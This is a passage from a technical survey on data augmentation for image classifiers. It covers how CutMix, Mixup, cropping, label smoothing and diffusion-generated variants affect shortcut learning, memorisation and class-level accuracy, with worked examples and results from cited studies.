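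A shortcut that covers more of the image would be worse. If grass fills five of eight patches and the cow fills one, equal weight per patch gives the grass five times as much influence as the cow. The network would then mistake a cow for a horse if the background were typical of horses. CutMix should therefore help the network learn a true feature it would otherwise miss, but it would not stop the network from using a shortcut and would favour whatever covers the largest area.

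This reasoning requires the shortcut to be perfectly reliable. If some horse photographs also carried the cow watermark, the same patch would have to count towards both classes, and the equal-weight solution would no longer be possible. The network would probably give the watermark less weight, but Oh and Yun's theorem does not determine how much.

The closest experiments use Mixup instead of CutMix, and their results seem to depend on how much the shortcut varies. Chidambaram and colleagues planted a different photograph each time as the shortcut, and Mixup helped. When they used random patterns instead, the networks fitted the training data immediately and did little better than guessing on the test images, so the methods were hard to compare. Chidambaram and Ge (2024) prove in *For Better or For Worse?* that a linear model trained with Mixup relies almost entirely on the feature that varies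 least, such as a fixed background or a watermark that looks the same in every photograph.

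## How much does the variety of augmented examples matter?

Researchers often explain augmentation by saying that it makes the training data more varied, which can mean several things. The training set can contain more copies of each photograph, the copies can come from more kinds of transformation, or each copy can show the same object, such as a cow, with new noise around it.

In the patch data model, adding identical copies of every photograph changes nothing, because each view keeps its share of the data and each photograph's noise keeps its weight in the average loss. Adding copies with new noise slows memorisation. Adding a new kind of transformation helps if it turns common views into rare ones, as flips do, or weakens a shortcut.

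### Affinity and diversity

In *Tradeoffs in Data Augmentation* (2021), Gontijo-Lopes, Smullin and colleagues tried to measure what makes an augmentation useful. They tested 204 augmentations on CIFAR-10 and more than 220 on ImageNet, most of them single transformations at different strengths, and gave each one two scores.

Affinity measures how well a network trained without augmentation classifies altered images. It is the network's accuracy on altered validation images divided by its accuracy on the originals. If the network gets 90% of the originals right but only 72% of the rotated versions, rotation has an affinity of 0.8.

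Diversity measures how hard the altered images are to fit. It is the final training loss of a network trained with the augmentation, divided by that of a network trained without it.

Neither score predicted accuracy on its own. Rotating half of the images by 45 degrees and applying Cutout both had affinities below 0.83, yet each raised test accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 2% over the baseline of 89.7%. When Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues increased the share of images rotated by 60 degrees from 10% to 90%, affinity fell steadily, while accuracy rose and then fell.

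Affinity and diversity together predicted accuracy better than either did alone. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues compared augmentations in pairs and checked whether the one that produced the more accurate model also had higher affinity or higher diversity. This held for 99.1% of pairs on CIFAR-10 and 97.5% on ImageNet.

These percentages are less impressive than they look, because a pair fails the test only when the better augmentation scores lower on both affinity and diversity. 75% of pairs would pass even if the scores were unrelated to accuracy and to each other, and every pair would pass if diversity always rose as affinity fell. *DivAug* (2021) found that the two scores do tend to move in opposite directions.

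Training loss also combines two effects that the patch model separates. It rises when changes in the noise make the images hard to memorise, which helps the network learn the cow, but it also rises when the augmentation hides the cow.

### Later tests of the two scores

*DivAug* introduced another measure, variance diversity, and found that accuracy generally improved as variance diversity increased. It suggested that some balance between diversity and affinity may work best. *A Comprehensive Survey on Data Augmentation* (2024) cites several experiments in which models benefited most from augmentations that scored highly on both. But Geiping and colleagues note that Marcu and Prügel-Bennett (2022) disagreed, finding that how much an augmentation distorts the data does not determine its value.

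More variety does not reliably improve a classifier's accuracy when a generative model alters the training images. *Advancing Fine-Grained Classification by Structure and Subject Preserving Augmentation* (2024) measured how different altered photographs looked from the originals. On all five datasets, a method called ALIA produced at least twice as much visual change as one called Real Guidance. Yet classifiers trained with ALIA were 0.2 to 1.7 points less accurate on four of the datasets, and 0.6 points more accurate on the fifth, which consists of textures.

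There is still no standard measure of diversity. *Measuring Diversity in Synthetic Datasets* (2025) describes newer measures based on the similarity between samples, which don't require training a network on the augmented data. For text, *Diversity-oriented Data Augmentation with Large Language Models* (2025) compares methods on five measures of diversity and on affinity and accuracy.

### What is one augmented image worth?

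Augmentation normally alters an image differently on each pass, so a network can see hundreds of versions of it. Shen and colleagues wanted to know how much a single altered copy helps. They built training sets of 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, which stayed fixed throughout training. In each set, a share p of the images were separate photographs and the rest were altered copies of those photographs. With p = 0.6, there were 30,000 photographs, and 20,000 of them had one altered copy each. With p = 0.2, there were 10,000 photographs with four altered copies each.

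Each network was a ResNet20 trained for 160 passes over its set, with results averaged over three runs. Adding altered copies made the network substantially more accurate than training on the same photographs alone. When at least half of the set consisted of separate photographs, the network was almost as accurate as one trained on 50,000 separate photographs, so in those sets an altered copy helped nearly as much as a new photograph.

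Shen and colleagues argue that the network probably didn't learn an invariance from this, because it saw at most one altered version of each photograph when p was 0.5 or more. They think moving a cat's ear by two pixels can help nearly as much as showing the network a new ear. However, 25,000 photographs with one altered copy each still provide 25,000 examples of how an image can change while keeping its label, so the network could have learned some invariance across photographs.

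The comparison with training on the photographs alone also favours the copies, because a set twice as large gives the network twice as many weight updates in 160 passes. The comparison with 50,000 separate photographs does not have this problem.

Geiping and colleagues estimated how many extra photographs would give the same benefit as an augmentation. They also tested a fixed number of altered versions of each photograph. With TrivialAug, a few versions provided most of the benefit of altering the images afresh on every pass. Several TrivialAug versions helped more than the same number of flipped versions, so the kind of transformation mattered as well as the number of copies.

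Replacing each photograph with a single TrivialAug version lowered accuracy. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues likewise found that augmentation helped only when it increased the number of distinct images. Both results are compatible with those of Shen and colleagues, who added altered copies to the photographs instead of replacing them and probably used milder alterations.

How much an augmented copy helps also depends on the test images. Geiping and colleagues trained networks on CINIC-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10, whose images are similar but processed slightly differently. Replacing every photograph with one altered version improved accuracy once the training set exceeded 75,000 images. Wider versions of ResNet-18 gained more from augmentation than narrower ones.

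### Adding variety only where learning is slow

If augmentation works by helping networks learn slow features faster, it should be most useful on the images that contain those features. *Do We Need All the Synthetic Data?* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method based on this idea, called TADA (targeted diffusion augmentation).

TADA first trains a network for a few passes through the data. Within each class, it sorts the images into two clusters by the network's outputs and selects the cluster with the higher average loss. In CIFAR-10, the selected images often show an object that is small, partly hidden or hard to separate from the background. Selecting images by cluster led to a final test error of 4.42% on this dataset, compared with 4.77% for selecting high-loss images and 4.87% for selecting misclassified images.

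TADA then creates variants of the selected images with a diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise step by step. TADA adds noise to a real photograph, and the model removes it, guided by a caption such as "a photo of a dog". A variant of a bird photograph might keep the bird's pose and the layout of the scene but change the colour of the bird's neck. Finally, TADA trains a new network on the original images and the variants.

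### Repeated images and generated variants

Repeating the slow images is a simpler way to emphasise them. Nguyen and colleagues compare the two approaches in a model where each image has one feature patch and one noise patch. A share α of the images show a fast feature and the rest show a weaker, slow one. The network has the cubic activation used earlier.

Suppose that each slow image appears k times, either as k identical copies or as the original and k − 1 generated variants. If the original dataset has N images, the new one has

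N_new = αN + k(1 − α)N.

Both methods increase the gradient for the slow feature equally, but they treat the noise differently. For a slow image with noise ξ that the network is memorising, the size of the noise gradient for a filter w is

(3k/N_new) ℓ (w·ξ)² ‖ξ‖² with repetition, and

(3/N_new) ℓ (w·ξ)² ‖ξ‖² with generation,

where ℓ is the slope of the loss on that image. Repetition therefore multiplies the learning of this noise by k relative to generation. The generated variants bring noise of their own, but each noise vector appears only once.

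If 300 of 1,000 images are slow and k is 3, the new dataset has 700 + 900 = 1,600 images, and the slow feature's share rises from 30% to 56% with either method. The noise in each original slow image has a weight of 3/1,600 in the average loss with repetition, but 1/1,600 with generation.

The table shows how this changes learning times in the patch model. It assumes a slow feature of length 1 and noise of length 7, and uses the same time scale as the earlier examples.

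| Training set | Slow feature | Noise of one slow image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original images | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| Each slow image three times | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Each slow image with two variants | 1.8 | 4.7 |

When trained on the original images, the network memorises the slow images before it learns their feature. Repeating images makes it learn both the feature and the noise 1.9 times as fast, so it still memorises the images first. When trained with generated variants, it learns the feature first.

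Repetition can still help when the slow feature competes with a fast one rather than with noise, because it reduces the fast feature's share of the data from 70% to 44%. Just Train Twice uses the same effect by repeating the images that a first network got wrong.

The theorem covers early training and assumes that the noise in a variant is independent of the noise in the original. The generated noise can be stronger than the original noise, as long as the network's average gradient towards it is less than k + 1 times that towards the original noise. Real variants only partly satisfy the independence assumption. A variant that preserves the layout of a photograph may also preserve some of the background clutter that made the photograph easy to memorise.

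### How much of the gain comes from new noise?

Nguyen and colleagues report that TADA improves accuracy by up to 2.8 points and that augmenting 30% to 40% of the data is enough. The 30% and 40% figures are for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but the 2.8-point gain came from Tiny-ImageNet, where TADA selected about 60% of the images. TADA also does not always generate fewer images than the dataset contains. Its best setting on CIFAR-10, k = 5, adds four variants for each of about 15,000 images, or about 60,000 in total.

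The benefit of targeting is clearer at k = 2, where each selected image gets one variant. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, generating variants of only the slow images gave a lower test error than generating variants of every image, or of the same number of images chosen at random. Targeting also helped when the copies came from TrivialAug instead of a diffusion model. On CIFAR-10, adding TrivialAug copies of the slow images reduced the error from 5.07% to 4.26%, while adding copies of all the images reduced it only to 4.48%.

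Comparing repeated images with generated variants of the same images helps isolate the effect of new noise. The table shows test error in per cent for k = 2.

| Dataset and network | Original images | Slow images repeated | Slow images with variants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 5.07 | 4.79 | 4.57 |
| CIFAR-10, Swin-T | 16.10 | 14.93 | 14.57 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvNeXt-T | 37.33 | 34.16 | 27.40 |
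| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 32.77 | 31.14 | 30.72 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 26.76 | 25.96 | 25.23 |

Variants beat repetition in all five cases, but repetition alone provided more than half of the improvement in four of them. The exception, ConvNeXt-T, had such a high error to begin with that it is a poor guide to well-trained networks. Some of the gain from repetition may come from longer training, because the larger dataset gives the network more updates per pass.

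The further gain from variants may not come entirely from new noise either. The diffusion models were trained on large collections of other images, so the variants can contain information that the original photographs did not.

The results for larger k partly fit the theory. On CIFAR-10, the error with variants fell from 4.57% at k = 2 to 4.42% at k = 5. With repetition, it rose from 4.79% to between 4.98% and 5.04%. This rise removed most of the benefit but did not make the network worse than one trained on the original images.

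Variants also have to differ from the originals by the right amount. At k = 2, the error was 4.94% when the diffusion model took 10 denoising steps, 4.56% at 50 and 4.99% at 100, though these differences of a few tenths of a point are small. A variant made with few steps is nearly a copy and keeps most of the original noise, while one made with many steps can lose the feature it was meant to preserve. This resembles the balance between affinity and diversity.

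The training loss is harder to reconcile with the theory. It was lower with variants than with repetition, but we might expect the opposite if repetition mainly made memorisation easier. By the definition of Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues, the repeated images would even count as more diverse than the variants. This may be because generated images are cleaner and easier to fit than real ones.

Nguyen and colleagues also found that the gradient varied less between batches with variants than with repetition. They prove that repetition adds variance because identical images can appear in the same batch. In their bound, this multiplies the variance by

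1 + [k(k − 1)(1 − α)/(α + k(1 − α))²] × B/N,

where B is the batch size. With k = 5, 30% slow images, batches of 128 and 50,000 original images, the increase is only about 0.3%. Most of any visible difference must therefore come from elsewhere, such as how much the gradients of individual images differ.

### Sharpness-aware minimisation

TADA imitates sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), an optimiser that looks for weights where the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly. At each step, SAM moves the weights a short distance in the direction that increases the loss, calculates the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. This roughly doubles the training time.

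In the patch model, the uphill move weakens the network's response to every feature, and strong responses shrink by a larger fraction. With the cubic activation, the gradient for a feature is proportional to the square of the response. If the uphill move weakens the response to the fast feature by 20% and to the slow one by 5%, their gradients fall to 64% and 90% of their previous values. The slow feature's learning speed relative to the fast one therefore rises by about 41%.

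SAM also slows memorisation. Nguyen and colleagues prove that early in training, if the uphill move weakens the response to some noise by a fraction r, SAM's gradient towards that noise is (1 − r)² times the ordinary one. TADA is designed to produce the same two effects by changing the data. The extra images speed up learning of the slow feature, and because their noise is new, they don't speed up memorisation.

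On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, ordinary SGD with TADA was more accurate than SAM without it. On CIFAR-10, SAM alone had a lower error (4.01%) than SGD with TADA at its best setting (4.42%).

If TADA and SAM both work by making learning speeds more even, using one should leave less for the other to correct. At k = 2 on CIFAR-10, TADA reduced the error by 0.51 percentage points with SGD and 0.32 with SAM. But SAM's error was lower to begin with, and the relative reductions were similar, at 10% with SGD and 8% with SAM. These results are therefore weak evidence that the two methods share a mechanism.

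Learning features at more even speeds is useful only if the slow features are worth learning. The experiments with the optimiser Muon showed that speeding up slow features is harmful when the network would otherwise have learned the true feature before a shortcut.

### The strength and range of transformations

Two studies from 2026 look at how much an augmentation changes the images. In *How Data Augmentation Shapes Neural Representations*, He, Williams and Harvey (2026) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with different kinds and strengths of augmentation and recorded each network's internal responses to 10,000 test images. Because the test images were unaltered, the responses show how augmentation changes the network's treatment of ordinary images, but not of altered ones.

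The responses of one layer form a cloud of points, one for each image. He and colleagues centre each cloud and scale it to a standard size, which gives a matrix Z. The distance between two networks is

arccos(max Tr(Z₂ᵀZ₁O)),

where the maximum is over all rotations and reflections O. The distance is zero if one cloud can be turned or mirrored to match the other exactly.

As an augmentation grew stronger, the networks' responses changed smoothly. A linear model given a network's responses to clean images could predict how much noise He and colleagues had added to its training images. Different kinds of augmentation shifted the responses in different directions. Weak augmentation changed the responses about as much as starting from different random weights did, while strong augmentation changed them more.

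Averaging the outputs of two networks improved accuracy more when their augmentations had led the networks further apart. This fits Allen-Zhu and Li's explanation that averaging helps when networks have learned different views. It suggests that using more kinds of transformation can change what a network learns in ways that using more copies of one kind does not. But we can't tell from the distance between two networks which features differ, or which of those features a network learned first.

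Bouyahia and colleagues study the range of an augmentation, which they call its group diameter: the greatest distance it can move an input. They start from a known bound on the gap between a model's average loss on new data and on its m training examples,

√(2R²I/m),

where R limits how much the loss varies and I measures how much information the trained model retains about the training data. A model that memorises its examples retains a lot. Halving I lowers the bound by about 29%.

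One bound on the generalization gap, the difference between training and test error, has three terms for augmented training. The first measures how far augmentation shifts the data distribution, the second how much the model depends on particular training examples, and the third how sensitive it is to the choice of transformations. Widening the range of transformations can reduce the dependence on individual examples, but it can also increase the shift and the sensitivity. A moderate range should therefore work best. In tests with small rotations and shifts of images of handwritten digits and clothing, the bound followed the measured gap.

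An augmented example's distance from the original is only a rough guide to whether the transformation is suitable. Flipping a photograph can change almost every pixel, yet Geiping and colleagues found that flips still helped on datasets too large for TrivialAug to help. Covering a distant cow with a small patch changes few pixels but removes the only true feature.

### Measuring learning speed directly

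None of these experiments measures how fast a network learns a feature when only the variety of the examples changes. Shen and colleagues kept the number of distinct images fixed, but they replaced separate photographs with altered copies and measured only accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues came closest by comparing repeated images with variants of the same images, but they measured test error, training loss and the variance of the gradient. He and colleagues examined the networks' responses only after training.

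A direct test would be to plant a known feature in images and track the network's response to it during training. One training set would contain identical copies of each image. The other would contain the same number of copies, with the feature unchanged but new noise around it in each copy. The patch model predicts that the response to the feature would grow equally fast on both sets at first, while memorisation would be slower on the set with new noise. If the response grew faster with new noise from the start, the benefit of variety would need a different explanation.

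## When does augmentation do harm or leave the shortcut in place?

A flipped photograph of a cow on grass still shows grass, so flips leave that shortcut as easy to learn as before. In the running example, a network trained with flips learns both views of the cow (2 units of time each) slightly before grass (2.5), but only because flips make the two views equally common. If cows had ten equally common views and flips swapped them in pairs, the network would still learn grass first.

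Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, found an untouched shortcut of this kind in ImageNet. Many training photographs of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, but no carton photographs in the validation set do. When they laid a similar watermark over every validation image, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. Networks trained with Cutout, Mixup or CutMix lost less accuracy overall (15 to 19 points), but their accuracy on cartons still rose by 32, 38 and 22 points. In a separate test, retraining only the last layer, with the watermark added to random training images of every class, cut the overall loss from 25.4 points to 5.8.

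Even an edit aimed at the shortcut can leave it in place. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) used a generative image editor to replace backgrounds and an automatic check to accept or reject the results. At most 0.3% of the accepted edits damaged the main object, but only 14% to 43% changed the type of background. On Waterbirds, these edits raised worst-group accuracy from 74.1% to 80.0%, compared with 94.0% for exact background swaps.

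### Suppressing one shortcut can expose another

Most photographs contain more than one possible shortcut. Li and colleagues built UrbanCars, a dataset in which each image shows a car, a background and a second object beside the car. The network has to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The background and the object each match the car in 95% of training images, independently of each other, so both fail to match in only 0.25%. The table shows accuracy in per cent, first on images with the same mixture as the training set and then on images where one or both shortcuts don't match the car.

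| Training method | Same mixture | Wrong background | Wrong object | Both wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 97.6 | 82.3 | 86.4 | 28.4 |
| Mixup | 98.3 | 85.7 | 89.0 | 36.5 |
| Cutout | 97.8 | 82.0 | 87.4 | 26.4 |
| CutMix | 96.6 | 51.6 | 91.8 | 10.1 |
| CF+F (alters shortcut cues) | 96.8 | 80.8 | 97.2 | 77.4 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7 | 94.6 | 94.0 | 90.8 |

CutMix reduced the accuracy drop caused by a wrong object but tripled the drop caused by a wrong background, from 15 points to 45. Methods that rebalanced or reweighted the data using labels for one shortcut had similar side effects. When the researchers discarded images until the object no longer predicted the car, the drop for wrong backgrounds grew from 15.4 points to 60.2.

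The drop can be larger without the network relying more on the remaining shortcut. Alavi analyses a linear model in which each feature contributes log(ρ/(1 − ρ)) to the margin, where ρ is the share of training examples in which the feature points to the right label. The contribution is negative when the feature misleads.

Suppose the car's shape matches the label in 85% of training images, the object in 90% and the background in 95%. Their contributions to the margin are 1.7, 2.2 and 2.9. An image in which only the background is wrong has a margin of 1.7 + 2.2 − 2.9 = 1.0, so the model classifies it correctly. If augmentation randomises the object, the object's contribution disappears and the margin falls to −1.2. The model gives the background the same weight as before, but the shape's contribution alone is too small to outweigh it. For an image in which both the object and the background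 are wrong, the same augmentation raises the margin from −3.4 to −1.2. Alavi proves that in this model, randomising more shortcuts never lowers worst-group accuracy, though it can lower accuracy on other groups.

This explains the results of rebalancing on UrbanCars well. All four methods, when given labels for either shortcut, increased the harm from the other shortcut but improved accuracy on images where both were wrong. It doesn't explain the result for CutMix, which lowered accuracy on those images from 28% to 10%. CutMix must have made the network rely more on the background. That fits the earlier inference from Oh and Yun's theorem that CutMix favours whatever covers the largest area, although their proof does not cover shortcuts that sometimes mislead.

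The evidence from ImageNet is weaker. Augmenting texture increased the watermark's effect on carton accuracy from 30 to 36 percentage points, but the validation set has only 50 carton images, so the increase amounts to three images.

Alavi tested the theory on bird photographs with two shortcuts, a background and a watermark. Randomising the background lowered accuracy on birds with a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%. Randomising the watermark lowered accuracy on birds with a misleading background from 91.9% to 86.2%. Worst-group accuracy still rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with random backgrounds, 85.8% with random watermarks, and 98.2% with both. The losses were much larger in a cat-and-dog task with eight planted shortcuts. Randomising four of them lowered accuracy by 42 points on images where only some of the other four were misleading.

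Methods that use a network's early mistakes to find shortcuts have trouble with several shortcuts at once, because the network learns them at different times. On UrbanCars, the network relied mainly on the background after one pass through the data and more on the co-occurring object after two. When Just Train Twice trained its first network for one pass, it therefore reduced the harm from wrong backgrounds but increased the harm from wrong objects. Training that network for two passes had the opposite effect.

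Li and colleagues propose the Last Layer Ensemble, which trains a separate last layer for each type of augmentation and weights the layers' outputs by the kind of change it detects in the test image. The method avoided the problem on UrbanCars, but someone must first identify the shortcuts. *MiMu* (2025) suggests that when there are several shortcuts, a weak one may reduce a network's reliance on a strong one, but it leaves their interaction as an open question.

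### Some classes lose the feature that identifies them

Random crops, the standard augmentation for ImageNet, can keep as little as 8% of a photograph. In *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022) varied this minimum from 100% down to 8%, averaging results over 20 ResNet-50 networks at each setting. Stronger cropping raised average accuracy but lowered accuracy on barn spiders from 68% to 46% and on academic gowns from 62% to 40%. The damage carried over to other tasks. When the researchers froze the networks and trained a new last layer on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, accuracy on one class fell from 70% to 30% as the original cropping became stronger.

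Balestriero and colleagues prove that if a transformation changes the correct answer but training keeps the old label, a network that fits all the altered images must have learned the wrong function. Cropping can change the correct answer for one class and not another. But the resulting wrong labels cannot be the only cause of uneven results across classes, because weight decay, which never alters an image, also helped some classes and hurt others. The effect of cropping also varied with the architecture. By their statistical test, it failed to improve 4.5% of classes with ResNet-50, 1.0% with a vision transformer and 0.1% with ConvNeXt-Tiny.

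Ambiguous labels account for much of the accuracy loss. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) repeated the analysis in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, using newer annotations that accept every plausible label for an image. For the 50 classes that cropping hurt most, the average loss shrank from 5 points to 1. The number of classes that lost more than 4 points fell from 83 to 37, and none lost more than 11. With the newer labels, accuracy on barn spiders was highest under the strongest cropping. ImageNet has separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and cropping mainly changed which of the two labels the network tended to predict.

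Other losses were real mistakes. A tight crop of a car may show only a wheel but is still labeled "car", so the network learns to call wheels cars. A crop of a graduation photograph labeled "academic gown" may keep the mortarboard and cut out the gown. This is worse than leaving the shortcut untouched, because the network can then get the label right only by using the shortcut. Of the confusions that Kirichenko and colleagues examined in the most affected classes, about 53% were between similar objects, such as a frying pan and a wok, 21% were between objects that appear together, 16% were ambiguous and 10% were between unrelated objects, such as a bath towel and a pillow.

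This is why Balestriero and colleagues did not fix the problem by switching off cropping for the classes it hurt. To stop the network from calling wheels cars, one has to change the crops of cars. In Kirichenko and colleagues' comparison, the 50 affected classes had an average accuracy of 53.9% with standard cropping and 43.0% when cropping was switched off for those classes alone. Adjusting the cropping of the 50 classes that the network increasingly predicted by mistake instead raised the affected classes' accuracy to 56.3% and lowered overall accuracy by only 0.1 points. Milder cropping for every class raised the affected classes' accuracy to 59.1% but lowered overall accuracy by 2.1 points.

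*The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) extends the earlier finding to methods that mix images. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) reports another remedy, a training method that narrows the accuracy gap between classes on five datasets.

### Softened labels favour uniform features

Label smoothing replaces a label of 100% cow with something like 95% cow and 5% not cow. The loss is then lowest at a margin of log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9, and rises on either side of it. Only a feature that looks the same in every photograph can give all of them this margin.

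Suppose a watermark always has a strength of 1, while the animal has a strength of 2 in half of the photographs and 4 in the others, and both features change sign with the label. A linear model that uses only the watermark reaches the lowest possible smoothed loss, 0.199, while one that uses only the animal cannot get below about 0.222. The model trained with smoothing therefore relies on the watermark and misclassifies an animal with the wrong one. Without smoothing, the classifier with the largest margin gives the animal twice as much weight as the watermark and classifies that image correctly.

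Chidambaram and Ge prove that label smoothing shares this preference with Mixup, which also softens labels. If the more variable feature separates the classes better, training with weight decay instead keeps at least half of the weight vector's squared length on that feature. In their experiments on images with planted shortcuts, label smoothing and Mixup failed to generalise at any setting in the usual range, whereas standard training with weight decay succeeded.

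The theorems about which feature a model comes to rely on cover only linear models, and in practice Mixup does not always make shortcuts worse. On UrbanCars, it slightly reduced the harm from both the background and object shortcuts, perhaps because the backgrounds and objects vary from image to image. However, Mixup did not increase reliance on the carton watermark either, even though the watermark varies less.

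### Does augmentation make wrong labels worse?

Zheng and Teng (2026) argue in *Understanding Data Augmentation under Label Noise* that augmentation amplifies uncertainty, whether or not the labels contain errors, and that its risks outweigh its benefits. In the patch model, by contrast, augmentation that supplies new noise should delay the damage from wrong labels, because a network can fit a randomly mislabelled photograph only by memorising its noise.

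They assume a convex loss and compare the loss a model reaches after K training steps with the lowest possible loss on correct labels. Without augmentation, the gap is at most of order

1/√K + ηLΔ_y,

where η is the share of wrong labels, Δ_y is the average size of a label error and L is the steepest slope of the loss. With augmentation, the bound gains a term LΔ_x, where Δ_x is the average distance that augmentation moves an input. If the acceptable error is ε, the share of wrong labels that training can tolerate falls from ε/(LΔ_y) to (ε − LΔ_x)/(LΔ_y). With ε = 0.2, L = Δ_y = 1 and Δ_x = 0.1, it falls from 20% to 10%.

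The added term is never negative, so this argument would count against any augmentation, however useful. Flips, for example, move almost every pixel, so Δ_x is large. But if an image and its mirror image are equally common in the data, averaging over flips cannot raise the expected error under a convex loss, as Chen, Dobriban and Lee proved. A looser upper bound allows a larger error but does not show that one occurs. Zheng and Teng acknowledge that their later bounds on the difference between the two risks do not show which risk is larger.

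They also give sufficient conditions for harm, by which they mean that wrong labels shift the best predictor further with augmentation than without it. One version requires

Δ_x/r ≥ (Lη_max + ε)/M,

where η_max limits the shift without augmentation, ε is now the small loss that remains after augmented training, and M is the largest possible loss. The distance r is one beyond which every predictor is assumed to change its answer. That assumption fails for flips, since a network can give the same answer for an image and its distant mirror image.

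Their second condition applies to predictors with outputs between 0 and v. It counts augmentation as harmful or beneficial if a predictor's average distance from the best predictor differs with and without augmentation by at least 2v plus the predictor's average outputs on original and altered inputs. But each distance is at most v, so the difference can never reach 2v, and the condition as printed cannot identify either harm or benefit.

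Experimental results are more mixed. Zheng and Teng report that Pereira and colleagues (2022) found augmentation could greatly improve accuracy even when 80% of labels were wrong, if the errors did not depend on the image's content. With ten classes and evenly spread errors, the correct label would still be the most common, at 20% compared with about 9% for each of the others. When the errors depended on the content, augmentation helped little and sometimes did harm. This fits the patch model, because the network can learn a feature that mislabelled images share without memorising them.

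Augmentation can also create wrong labels, for example when an image editor changes the bird along with the background. In Alavi's linear model, the share of such edits that training can tolerate is

(p − q)/(2p − 1),

where p is the reliability of the true feature and q is that of the one shortcut that augmentation has not randomised. With p = 0.95 and q = 0.9, the limit is 5.6%. If augmentation has randomised every shortcut, q is 0.5 and the limit rises to 50%. On the bird photographs with randomised backgrounds, 5% of bad edits lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. The limits Alavi had predicted were too high until he allowed for the unequal class sizes, which reduced them to 3% with only the background randomised and 21% with both shortcuts randomised.

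### When regularisation helps and when it biases the fit

In linear regression, we can calculate the error itself instead of a bound. Morisset and colleagues show that when augmentation leaves labels alone, the average squared loss over altered copies equals, apart from a constant, the loss on the average altered features plus

θᵀΛθ,

where θ holds the weights and Λ is the average covariance of the features across altered copies of an input.

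Consider a single feature with a mean square of 1 and a true weight of 1. The labels contain random errors with variance τ², and augmentation adds noise with mean zero and variance v to the feature. The fitted weight is then the ordinary estimate divided by 1 + v, and its expected squared error is

(v² + τ²/n)/(1 + v)².

With five examples and τ² = 1, adding noise with v = 0.2 lowers the error from 0.20 to 0.17. With 500 examples, the same augmentation raises the error from 0.002 to 0.029, because the ordinary estimate was already accurate and augmentation mostly biases it towards zero. If the label errors are a hundred times larger, augmentation helps again, even with 500 examples. The best value of v is τ²/n, so the best augmentation here is stronger when labels are noisier. Augmentation therefore does not always amplify uncertainty, at least when the errors are random. Consistent errors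 would shift the estimate, and this kind of augmentation cannot correct that shift.

An augmentation that changes the average input adds a different bias. If a model trains only on copies whose feature has been reduced by a fifth, its fitted weight approaches 1.25 times the correct value, and adding more such copies does not remove the error.

The penalty can also determine whether a model uses a true feature or a shortcut. Suppose the cow and the grass both match the label perfectly in training, so any two weights that add up to 1 fit the original data. If augmentation varies only one of them, the penalty moves all the weight to the other, so varying only the cow makes the model rely entirely on the grass.

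In the one-feature example, bias grows steadily with v. Morisset and colleagues found that it need not when a model's features differ from those that generate the labels. In their simulations, augmentation could greatly reduce variance and improve accuracy without steadily increasing bias. They note that earlier work by Lin and colleagues (2024) gave only upper bounds on the error and assumed that augmentation leaves the average input unchanged, which excludes cases like the reduced feature above.

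### What can a practitioner check?

The simplest check before training is to look at a random sample of altered images and see whether each still shows the object and whether the suspected shortcut has changed. The sample must be large enough to detect the error rate that matters. If none of 50 edits has changed the label, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 5.8%. Ruling out a rate above the 3% limit in the bird experiment would take about 100 edits with no label changes.

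Alavi tests which edits matter on a network trained without the augmentation. The test measures how much each candidate edit moves the margin, compared with irrelevant edits of the same kind, such as swapping one water background for another. Checking only whether the prediction changes is less reliable, because other shortcuts can keep the prediction the same. With eight planted shortcuts, that check found none in three of five runs, while the margin test found all eight. Alavi recommends applying the useful edits to every training image, because a network that also sees unedited images can still rely partly on the shortcut.

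Kirichenko and colleagues recommend training a second model with milder augmentation and comparing the two class by class. The comparison should cover both how often each model misses a class and how often it predicts that class by mistake, because the class whose augmentation needs changing may not be the one that loses accuracy. A single score for the whole dataset, such as average accuracy or affinity, can hide losses in individual classes.

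If the shortcuts are known, testing each combination of them separately would reveal a problem like the one with CutMix on UrbanCars, where accuracy on the usual mixture fell by only one point. Unknown shortcuts are harder to detect because two different causal processes can produce identical training data but differ in which feature will remain reliable. A practitioner needs data from another setting or outside knowledge of how the labels arose to tell the two processes apart.

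## How much of the failure on new kinds of data does this explain?

If learning speed explains why networks fail on new kinds of data, making a network learn a shortcut more slowly, or the true feature faster, should improve its accuracy on data where the shortcut doesn't predict the correct label. A full test would change only how fast the network learns one feature. It would track the network's response to that feature during training, to confirm that the speed changed, and then measure accuracy on out-of-distribution (OOD) data, which comes from a different distribution than the training data. Each existing experiment leaves out part of this test. For example, when Shen and colleagues moved a planted row of pixels, accuracy rose on images without the row, but they did not track how quickly the network learned it.

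Seeing a network fail on new kinds of data is the weakest evidence of how much of the failure spurious features explain. Repairing a trained network or changing its training objective gives stronger evidence. Changing how well one feature predicts the label in the training data comes closest to a full test.

### Early demonstrations and benchmarks

The example of cows and grass goes back to *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018). *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025) recounts that a network that has mostly seen cows in pastures becomes much less accurate when the cows are somewhere unusual, such as a beach. Also in 2018, Geirhos and colleagues showed that networks trained on ImageNet rely more on texture than on shape, and that increasing their use of shape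 made them more robust.

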